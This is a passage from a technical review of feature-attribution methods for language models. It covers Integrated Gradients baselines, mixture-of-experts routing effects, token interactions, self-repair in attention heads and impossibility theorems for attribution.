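BERT and similar models are trained to fill in masked words, so they learn an embedding for a token that hides information. Enguehard argues that this makes the mask a better baseline than padding, because training on random gaps should leave the mask about equally close to every word, whereas an untrained padding embedding could lie near some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask but for nearly the opposite reason, suggesting that training may have altered the padding embedding. They found that with 10 tokens, the model's output was 0.48 for masks and 0.97 for padding, and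 with 100 tokens it was 0.07 and 1.12. The mask does better on the near-zero check, but the product example shows that this is weak evidence for a baseline.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, provide stronger evidence because they knew which tokens mattered. They added artificial tokens to part of the training data so that those tokens determined the label, and confirmed that the trained classifiers relied on them. They then measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked tokens that were the planted ones. The tests covered three datasets and three kinds of planted rule. Averaging their nine results for each baseline of Integrated Gradients gives:

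| Baseline | BERT, logit | BERT, probability | LSTM, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (unknown-word token for the LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Zero | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

The mask baseline was best or tied for best for BERT's logit in eight of the nine tests. Its lead over the zero baseline nearly disappeared when the target was the probability instead of the logit. On the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the zero baseline was slightly ahead. So the best baseline depended on both the model and the target.

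The differences between baselines are larger on individual datasets than in the averages. When a single planted token decided the label, the padding baseline scored 0.79 and the zero baseline 0.29 on short film reviews, but on long reviews zero scored 0.59 and padding 0.28. Gradient norm, which needs no baseline, averaged 0.98 on BERT and worked better for this task than any of the baselines.

The mask's advantage may also weaken after fine-tuning. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME, a method that replaces random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Replacing tokens with BERT's unknown-word token gave better results than masking in almost all configurations. They suggest this is because the unknown-word token still appeared in the classifiers' fine-tuning data, but the mask did not. Erasing tokens gave lower precision on average than replacing them.

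### Models without a mask

All this evidence comes from classifiers, mostly earlier models that could see a whole sentence at once. A standard autoregressive model has no mask token because it learns to predict the next token from the complete text before it. For such models, Enguehard recommends padding as the baseline, while Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero vectors.

Ye and colleagues compared zero vectors with padding tokens as baselines for Integrated Gradients on Gemma-2-2B, a small autoregressive model. Their prompts contained worked examples of a task, one of which showed which rule applied, and they checked whether Integrated Gradients gave that example a high score. Zero vectors did better on all six tasks, but this result covers only one model and artificial tasks. It also doesn't show that zero is a good baseline, since Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline was the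 least accurate gradient method in the study.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose changing the model instead. They describe Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that learns to restore tokens replaced by a mask. The share of masked tokens ranges from none to all during training, so they argue that the model learns to represent the mask as "no information at this position". They say zero embeddings and padding tokens can't do this in an autoregressive model, because it never learned to treat them as missing information. Masking can also be added to models other than diffusion models. They credit earlier work with doing this during fine-tuning, and extend the idea to initial training.

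Madsen and colleagues have a stake in this conclusion because they work at Guide Labs, which built Steerling-8B and presents it as an interpretable alternative to ordinary models. Nguyen, whose OLMoE experiments appear throughout this discussion, also works there and co-wrote the paper.

The argument is convincing for methods that mask whole tokens, such as leave-one-out and Shapley values, because Steerling-8B was trained on many texts with some tokens masked and others intact. It is weaker for Integrated Gradients, the method that Madsen and colleagues use. They describe the path from the mask to the real token as a series of states that the model was trained on, but training replaces whole tokens and never produces an embedding that is 40% mask and 60% "dog". Even with a trained mask as the starting point, most of the path is still unfamiliar to the model.

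### The points in between

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, made this objection about ordinary word embeddings. A straight line from a padding token to "good" passes through vectors that belong to no word. The model never learned to process them, so its gradients there may be misleading. Their repair bends the line so that it passes near real words:

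1. Start at the word and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. One version picks the neighbour that will need the least adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust the anchor so that every coordinate lies between the original word and the baseline. This gives the next point on the path.
4. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points, then add up the gradients along it.

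Suppose the word is at (1, 1), the baseline at (0, 0) and the anchor at (0.7, 1.2). The anchor's first coordinate is already in range. Its second is not, so the method replaces it with a value one small step from the word's coordinate towards the baseline's. On a ten-step path that step is 0.1, so the new point is (0.7, 0.9).

The resulting points are closer to real words but don't match them exactly. On one set of film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Discretized Integrated Gradients beat the original Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, all for sentiment classification.

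The reason for the improvement is less clear. On a second set of reviews, the score on Sanyal and Ren's main test improved from −0.446 to −0.878, where lower is better. Choosing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary was enough to reach −0.834. Across all settings, the distance to real words correlated only weakly with performance (0.32).

Even a path made entirely of real words could have a second problem, because Integrated Gradients changes all the tokens at once. Ye and colleagues point out that a path to "excellent" might plausibly pass through "okay" and "good", which are weaker versions of the same idea, but a prompt made of worked examples has no obvious weaker version. When every example has half faded, the prompt may no longer define the same task, and the gradient at that point may reflect how the model handles some other task. They suggest this as a possible reason for the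 method's poor results but haven't tested it directly.

Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients avoids this by fading one word at a time and leaving the rest of the text intact. For word $i$, the baseline is the original text with only that word masked. Completeness then holds separately for each word. Before a final rescaling, the score of word $i$ is

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked})$$

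With an exact integral, Sequential Integrated Gradients gives each token its leave-one-out score, which two runs of the model would give directly. As with leave-one-out, the scores need not add up to the total change in the model's output between the baseline and the full input. In Enguehard's experiments on BERT with 50 steps, they missed that total by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

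The amount of computation grows with the length of the text. Explaining BERT's predictions on a sample of 2,000 long film reviews took about five days on one graphics card. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, a 50-step path for each token would need 500,000 gradient calculations, while ordinary Integrated Gradients needs 50.

Enguehard compared these methods with both baselines. The test replaces the 20% of words with the highest scores and records how much the log-probability of the predicted class changes, so more negative numbers are better. These are the results on short film reviews:

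| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.95 | −1.96 | −0.66 | −0.98 |
| Discretized | −1.22 | −1.69 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Sequential | −1.99 | −2.02 | −1.30 | −1.19 |

The discretized method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset when the baseline was the padding token, but did worse in all nine when the baseline was the mask token. This reversal suggests that some of the problems Sanyal and Ren attributed to straight-line paths came from the padding token.

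In the table, gradient times input gives different results in the padding and mask columns, especially for BERT, even though it uses no baseline. This is probably because the test replaced words with the same token that served as the baseline. If so, the columns show results from slightly different tests, and each test favours methods that use its token. The sequential method has a further advantage because its score measures the effect of masking a word, and the test then masks words. Comparing methods within a column is safer, and the reversal appears in that comparison.

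A later fix has a similar problem. Sinha Roy and Kundu space points evenly along the straight line, then move each one towards a nearby word. They use the mask as their baseline and report a score of −1.65 for DistilBERT on the same short reviews, against −0.95 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. But −0.95 matches the result Sanyal and Ren got with padding, so some of the gain may come from the baseline.

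The discretized method may also be less numerically accurate than Sanyal and Ren reported. They gave an average completeness error of 4.9% for DistilBERT on these reviews, but Sinha Roy and Kundu measured a median error of 33% for the same model and dataset, and 110% for BERT on longer reviews.

### When the model switches experts along the path

Completeness requires the output to change smoothly enough for the gradients to account for the whole change. Mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE break this condition. In these models, a router selects the experts for each token and combines their results using continuous weights. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the prompt, the router may swap one expert for another, causing a jump in the output that the gradients don't include.

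A function of one variable shows the effect. Let $f(x) = x$ below 0.5 and $f(x) = x + 1$ from 0.5 upwards. The output rises by 2 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1 and misses half the change, no matter how many steps it uses.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the true change in output, as a percentage of that change, on OLMoE with 60 factual questions and a zero baseline. When the router made a new selection at every point on the path, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. At 121%, the error was larger than the change that the scores were supposed to divide up. All three step counts are within the range that Sundararajan and colleagues considered sufficient.

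Nguyen then recorded which experts the router selected for the real prompt and kept that selection fixed along the whole path, while letting the continuous weights vary. The median gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Freezing the selection reduced the gap on all 60 questions with 50 steps, and on 57 of them with 200. This is good evidence that switching experts caused most of the error on OLMoE. The same code gave almost exact results on a linear model, so a programming mistake is unlikely.

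The size of the benefit may not carry over to other models. In pilot runs on two more mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B, the gap was again large and erratic when the router made new selections. Freezing the selections changed the gap substantially but didn't bring it down to a stable low level. On Steerling-8B, which has no such switching, the gap generally shrank with more steps. On the base version, it fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. Steerling-8B differs from OLMoE in many other ways, so Nguyen compares only the direction of the trend, not the size of the gaps.

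Freezing the choice of experts also means that the scores explain what the selected experts did with the prompt, but not why the router selected them. If "Translate" matters mainly because it leads the router to send later tokens to experts that handle French, the scores leave out that contribution.

A ranking of tokens can still be useful when the gap is large. On OLMoE, Nguyen's rankings beat random ones for 91% of the answer tokens in a test that removed high-scoring tokens first, and for 78% in a test that restored them first. The size of the gap was only weakly correlated with success on either test (−0.26 and −0.22). The gap matters more for claims about how much attribution tokens receive. Another baseline or a frozen router could considerably change the 29% of attribution that went to OLMoE's generated prefix.

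## Why can one score per token misdescribe a computation spread across the model?

Even after we choose a target, a baseline and the tokens that may receive credit, a list with one score per token leaves out how the tokens combine. The table below shows this with two tokens, where 1 means a token is present and 0 means it is missing. The OR output is 1 when at least one token is present, and the AND output is 1 only when both are.

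| Token 1 | Token 2 | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores explain the last row, where AND and OR both output 1. For AND, as in the earlier example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, leave-one-out gives each token 1 and the Shapley value gives each ½. For OR, removing either token leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out gives both tokens 0. With the Shapley value, whichever token is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets the credit. Each token comes first in one of the two orders, so both score ½.

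| Method | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Gradient methods differ in the same way. A smooth version of OR is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, and a smooth version of AND is $x_1x_2$. At the input (1, 1), gradient times input gives the leave-one-out scores, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the Shapley scores.

Each method's arithmetic is correct, but three rows of the table can differ from the empty prompt, and two scores cannot represent three independent numbers. With $n$ tokens, there are $2^n - 1$ such rows and only $n$ scores.

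Both cases are common in prompts. A contract might give the payment deadline in its second clause and again in an annex. If someone asks a model for the deadline, leave-one-out gives both passages a score near 0, the same as an unrelated clause about parking. A user who trimmed the prompt by cutting low-scoring passages would delete both and lose the answer. In an AND case, a prompt might contain the premises "Every form signed by Ortiz is void" and "Ortiz signed form 12", and the model needs both to conclude that form 12 is void. Shapley values give each premise half the credit, just as they give half to each copy of the deadline, so the scores don't show that the user can safely delete one copy of the deadline but neither premise.

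Repetition also dilutes Shapley scores. If a prompt contains ten copies of a fact and any one of them is enough, each copy gets 0.1 and can rank below a word that matters only slightly. Reasoning models often restate their intermediate results, which dilutes the scores of reasoning steps in the same way. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) measures how much attribution splits when a prompt repeats an instruction, and treats less splitting as better. A map that puts all the credit on one copy is easier to read, but it suggests that the model relies more on that copy than on the others, which may not be true.

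The number missing from the two lists of scores is the interaction between the tokens. In the notation of the Shapley formula, it is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

For AND this comes to $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, and for OR it comes to $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A positive interaction means that the tokens have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they are redundant.

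*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". But hiding "never" makes the model's prediction negative, so "fails" contributes positively only when "never" is present. A reader who sees "fails" highlighted as praise may well conclude that the classifier is broken.

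### Why transformers are not additive

People often read attribution scores as predictions. If a token scores 0.3, deleting it should lower the target by 0.3, and deleting several tokens should lower it by the sum of their scores. This amounts to assuming an additive model, in which each token $t_i$ has a fixed weight $w(t_i)$ and $b$ is a constant:

$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

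Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer cannot compute such a function, apart from some trivial exceptions. Their argument uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on:

1. Every position holds the same embedding, so every position has the same value vector.
2. Attention weights add up to one. The attention block therefore outputs a weighted average of identical vectors, which is that same vector however long the text is.
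3. The feed-forward block receives the same input at every position, so the next layer starts from identical vectors too. This repeats up to the last layer.
4. The model's output is therefore the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1.5 would have to raise its output by 13.5.

The exceptions are functions that are constant or depend only on the first token, which a transformer can compute. The proof also assumes a model with no information about position. Real models have this information, so they can tell the copies apart, and step 1 fails. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, and they support this argument with experiments on ordinary models.

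The experiment used artificial reviews built from a vocabulary of ten words, each of which added a fixed amount to the log odds of a positive label. Transformers trained on these reviews gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated, while simple fully connected networks came close to the correct linear increase. The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5, but the Shapley values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. Dividing a constant output among more copies of the word would produce this pattern.

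The theorem rules out only an exact match on all texts, so a transformer could still be nearly additive for small changes to one prompt. It also compares texts of different lengths, so it applies most directly to deleting tokens. The argument does not apply if a method replaces tokens and keeps the length fixed, because a layer that attends equally to all positions and applies a linear function to the average is then additive. A Shapley value is still a correct average of a token's effects, but it cannot in general predict the result of removing a particular group of tokens.

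As a replacement, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token two scores. The value $v_i$ is the output the token would produce on its own, and the importance $s_i$ determines how much weight it gets beside other tokens:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "the" has a value of 1 and "awful" has a value of −2 and nine times the weight. Alone, "the" produces a mildly positive output of 1. Together, they produce $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.7$. A single score for "the" cannot show both that it is positive alone and that its contribution is negligible next to "awful".

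When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, SLALOM predicted the effect with up to 70% lower squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation. The gain in ranking tokens was much smaller. On a standard perturbation test for film reviews, where lower scores are better, SLALOM and SHAP both averaged 0.032 and relevance propagation averaged 0.041. With 5,000 samples, SLALOM took 2 to 4 seconds per text and SHAP took about 12, but relevance propagation took 0.02 seconds.

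SLALOM also has a limitation that matters for reasoning: its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it can never exceed the largest of them. It handles the repeated deadline well, because a second copy leaves the average unchanged. But if each premise about Ortiz produces an output of 0 alone, no weights can make the two together produce 1. The method fits sentiment, where individual words make the verdict more positive or negative, better than it fits deduction.

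### When other parts of the model make up the loss

Attention heads inside a model can be redundant, like the tokens in the OR table, even when the prompt itself is not. In a standard example, GPT-2 Small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced much of this prediction to three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the end of the text. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit of "Mary" normally exceeds that of "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changed this margin by just 0.28, because eight other heads made up most of the loss. Removing the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

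Researchers call the effect self-repair, and they can measure it because each component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum. A head's direct effect is the part of a logit that comes straight from that head. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. Scoring the head by removal would give it 0.2, less than half of what it contributed in the intact model.

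McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had found this on a larger scale in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the logit of the most likely token, also reduced it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with missing parts could not explain the effect.

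Rushing and Nanda repeated the test with single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the logit. They traced part of the repair to a few neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

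Another part came from the final normalisation layer, which involves no backup at all. This layer divides the running sum by a number $S$ that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the layer divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains grows. The change in the logit is then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE}$$

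where $\Delta \text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5, although no other component has done anything different. Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of this rescaling at around 30%, as a rough indication only. They doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

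### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in when another is removed were already active and counteracting it, and that the removal only leaves their effect unopposed. Comparing the model before and after a single deletion can't distinguish this from a backup switching on, so they varied the strength of the signal gradually.

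They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation for the opposite statement and 0 is the midpoint. At each setting they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$ to the verdict. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then rise after some threshold. They found something close to a straight line:

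$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose a unit has $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -1$. It contributes −0.8 in the intact model, opposing the verdict, and 0.2 when the signal falls to the midpoint. A researcher who compared only these two states would record a gain of 1.0 and might call the unit a backup, although the same rule produces both contributions. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight.

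Of the 81 later units examined, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings reasonably well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In the GPT-2 Small circuit for "Mary", seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

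The scale also shows how arbitrary an ordinary deletion can be. If a neuron's activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to $\lambda = -3$, far beyond the opposite answer's value of $\lambda = -1$. The baseline problem therefore also applies to interventions inside the model.

This is good evidence that some apparent self-repair is released opposition, but it doesn't establish that all of it is. The main results cover one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output vocabulary related to truth or falsity. Three of the ten reachable heads in GPT-2 Small did not clearly fit the rule.

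Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name. Other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the predicted name contributed 0.32 logits, about a third of the total, because they now suppressed it less. The net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation accounts for the small remainder. The 0.51 could still include unidentified counterweights, because Gupta and colleagues measured each component before and after removal rather than varying the signal gradually.

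They also found less self-repair in larger models. They compared six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data, at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored slightly more than the full amount, while the largest, with 12 billion, lost 0.38 logits. Removal may therefore understate a component's importance less in larger models, at least on this task. Today's leading models are far larger than these, and the trend may not continue at their size.

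The dispute over mechanism matters less for scoring tokens than one might expect. Removing a token also changes the inputs to every head that used it, so a leave-one-out score measures the effect after later components have responded. The score is suitable for predicting what happens without the token, but it is a poor guide to how the intact model used the token. Gradients don't help with redundancy either. In the smooth OR function, each input has a gradient of zero while the other is present. Gong and colleagues similarly prove that a perfect backup component and an irrelevant one can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone, so no score computed from those three measurements can distinguish them.

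### What interaction scores recover

Their remedy is to measure each component's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of other components. A backup's effect grows between the two measurements, which distinguishes it from an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 Small and ranked the other 141 heads by this growth. A known backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, no better than guessing. The method therefore detects effects specific to the name movers rather than general disruption.

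The ranking makes many errors near the top, with an average precision of 0.56 where 1 would be perfect. But the method takes little compute, since it needs only two runs per candidate and two shared reference runs, or 284 runs for this model on each batch of prompts. Those runs capture interactions of every order between the candidate and the removed set. However, the analyst must already know which components to remove first.

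Nobody has such a list for the tokens of a new prompt, so the obvious approach is to try all the combinations. Their number grows quickly:

| Tokens | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ |

According to Kang and colleagues, benchmarks for methods that enumerate interactions stop at about 20 features. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides many tokens at once, in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, so that each important combination changes the outputs in a recognisable way. An algorithm for decoding noisy messages then identifies those combinations. For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model.

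In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this roughly tenfold. They noticed that when a large group of features interacts strongly, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, it reproduced the model's outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a linear model with one weight per feature.

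Interaction scores can be informative where single-token scores are not. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a question came with 128 sentences of context, and human annotators had marked the three needed to answer it. SPEX returned exactly those three as the most important three-way interaction. In another test, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error to both occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model answering the familiar puzzle instead of the altered one.

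These methods still take a lot of compute for long inputs. Butler and colleagues tested at most $8n \log_2 n$ runs for $n$ features. That is about 5,300 runs for 100 tokens, 80,000 for 1,000 and over a million for 10,000, and each run takes more compute as the prompt gets longer. Their experiments went up to 512 words. SPEX can fail when many interactions matter at once, and ProxySPEX can fail when the interactions lack the nested structure that trees learn well. Both teams also acknowledge that long lists of interactions are hard for people to read.

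Interaction scores also depend on the choice of baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with baseline $(a, b)$, the interaction is $(1-a)(1-b)$, which is 1 for the baseline (0, 0), 0 for (0, 1) and 2 for (0, −1). So whether two premises appear to work together can depend on what replaces them.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) instead derives interactions from an existing attribution method. Using AttnLRP on Gemma 3, it adds pairs such as "honey" and "butter" to a map that had highlighted "recipe", "vegan" and "butter". The paper compares these pairs with human-labelled pairs to test whether they make sense to a reader. This is a weaker test than removing the pairs and observing how the output changes.

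### Attribution to internal components

Token scores, even for combinations of tokens, describe only how the output depends on the input. To find out which parts of the model produced the output, researchers apply the same methods to heads, neurons or internal features, which are patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) examined pairs of such features in Llama-3.2-1B. One feature responded to tokens beginning with "J" and another to "Jacob", and their interaction was negative (−0.375), as one would expect if they carry overlapping evidence. The "J" feature also had a positive interaction (0.156) with a feature for given names. If features had been ranked only by their individual scores, the "J" feature would have fallen just below the cut-off and been left out of the explanation.

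Some methods try to connect token scores to the model's internal components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) treats a token's score as the sum of all the paths from that token through the model to the target. The same calculation gives interactions between components, which predicted the effects of knocking those components out. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the paths revealed a mechanism that suppresses the repeated name, and the token scores reflected it. Separating the paths helps because a supporting path and an opposing path can cancel, leaving an ordinary token score near zero.

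An internal explanation can also be fairly small. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammatical agreement task. But agreement depends on a single word form, and longer texts involve more components at more positions. Anthropic reported in its 2025 post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that understanding one of the model's internal circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers.

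## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Much of the case for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values rests on properties such as completeness. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that these properties do not guarantee useful scores. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. For a rich enough class of models, no test that uses only such a method's scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

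People often hope to learn from an attribution how the model behaves near the input. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. A developer may want to know whether a chatbot would have answered differently if the prompt had named another customer.

### One score, two slopes

A single input is enough to show why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare two functions:

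$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 4x & \text{if } x \le \tfrac{1}{2} \\ 3 - 2x & \text{if } x > \tfrac{1}{2} \end{cases}$$

The first rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second climbs to 2 at the midpoint and falls back to 1.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | +1 | −2 |
| Output at 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

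Because there is only one input, completeness fixes its score at $1 - 0 = 1$. For $g$, Integrated Gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second, which gives 1. The Shapley value is also 1 for both functions.

Suppose a user wants to know if a small increase in the input would raise the output. It would for $f$ but not for $g$, even though both functions have the same output and the same scores at that input. A user who reads a positive score as "more of this raises the output" will therefore be wrong about $g$.

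No rule for interpreting the score can do better than a coin toss on both functions. The score is the same for both, so any rule must output "rising" with the same probability $p$ for each. It is then correct for $f$ with probability $p$ and for $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These add up to 1 for every $p$, which is also the total for a coin toss.

### The general statement

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The user picks two possible behaviours of the model near the input $x$. $H_1$ is the set of models with one behaviour, and $H_0$ is the set of models with the other. A test $h$ takes the list of scores $\phi(f)$ and returns the probability of deciding for $H_1$. Its sensitivity and specificity are

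$$\mathrm{sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \mathrm{spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big]$$

Sensitivity is the chance of a correct decision when the model belongs to $H_1$, and specificity is the chance of a correct decision when it belongs to $H_0$. The infimum means that each is measured on the least favourable model in its set. A guess that ignores the scores and picks $H_1$ with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$. The theorem is that no test does better:

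$$\mathrm{sens}(h) + \mathrm{spec}(h) \le 1$$

"Complete" has nearly the same meaning as before, except that the baseline can be a distribution $\mu$ of inputs instead of a single one. The scores then add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over $\mu$. "Linear", in the sense that the proof needs, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$. The score of feature $j$ must be the score that $g_j$ would get on its own. Together, the two properties determine the score for such models:

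$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\big[g_j(X_j)\big]$$

The score depends on $g_j$ only through its value at the input and its average over the baselines.

The theorem assumes that the class of models includes piecewise linear functions that can behave either way near the input and bend freely elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also assumes that the baseline distribution puts some probability outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. In the example, a baseline of 0 meets this second condition if the user asks about inputs within 0.1 of 1.

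The proof then generalises the two-function example:

1. Pick a feature and build two models that agree at $x$ but behave differently in that feature nearby.
2. Outside the neighbourhood, raise or lower one of the functions until both have the same average over the baselines.
3. Make the two models identical in every other feature.
4. All the scores now agree, so any test returns the same probability $p$ for both models. Its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

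The result also applies to anything computed from the scores, such as a ranking, a top-five list or a coloured map, because these cannot contain information that the scores lack.

### Querying the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks as well as to slopes. One is algorithmic recourse, which means advising someone what to change to get a different decision. The other is finding spurious features, which a model uses although they have no real connection to the answer. In their experiments on neural networks trained on tabular and image data, Integrated Gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing. These experiments matter because the theorem alone does not show whether ordinary training ever produces functions like $g$. They do not show how often these methods fail in the same way on language models.

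They advise defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. They found that this can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. For the loan applicant, it means running the model with a range of higher incomes and counting the approvals. For $f$ and $g$, one extra run at 1.1 answers the question.

The number of model runs needed depends on the precision required. Bilodeau and colleagues mention about 20,000. For comparison, a standard bound on sampling error calls for about 18,400 runs to estimate a proportion to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, but only about 740 for five points. A small tabular model can do 20,000 runs quickly, but a language model with a long prompt needs a lot of compute to do that many. Many questions about a prompt are narrower, though. For example, a developer needs only two runs to find out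 how replacing one name changes the log-probability of a given answer.

### How far does the theorem reach?

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a single pair of models that serves as a counterexample rules out a guarantee, even if the scores are informative about nearly every model trained in practice. To restore the guarantee, the user must know something about the model that excludes such counterexamples.

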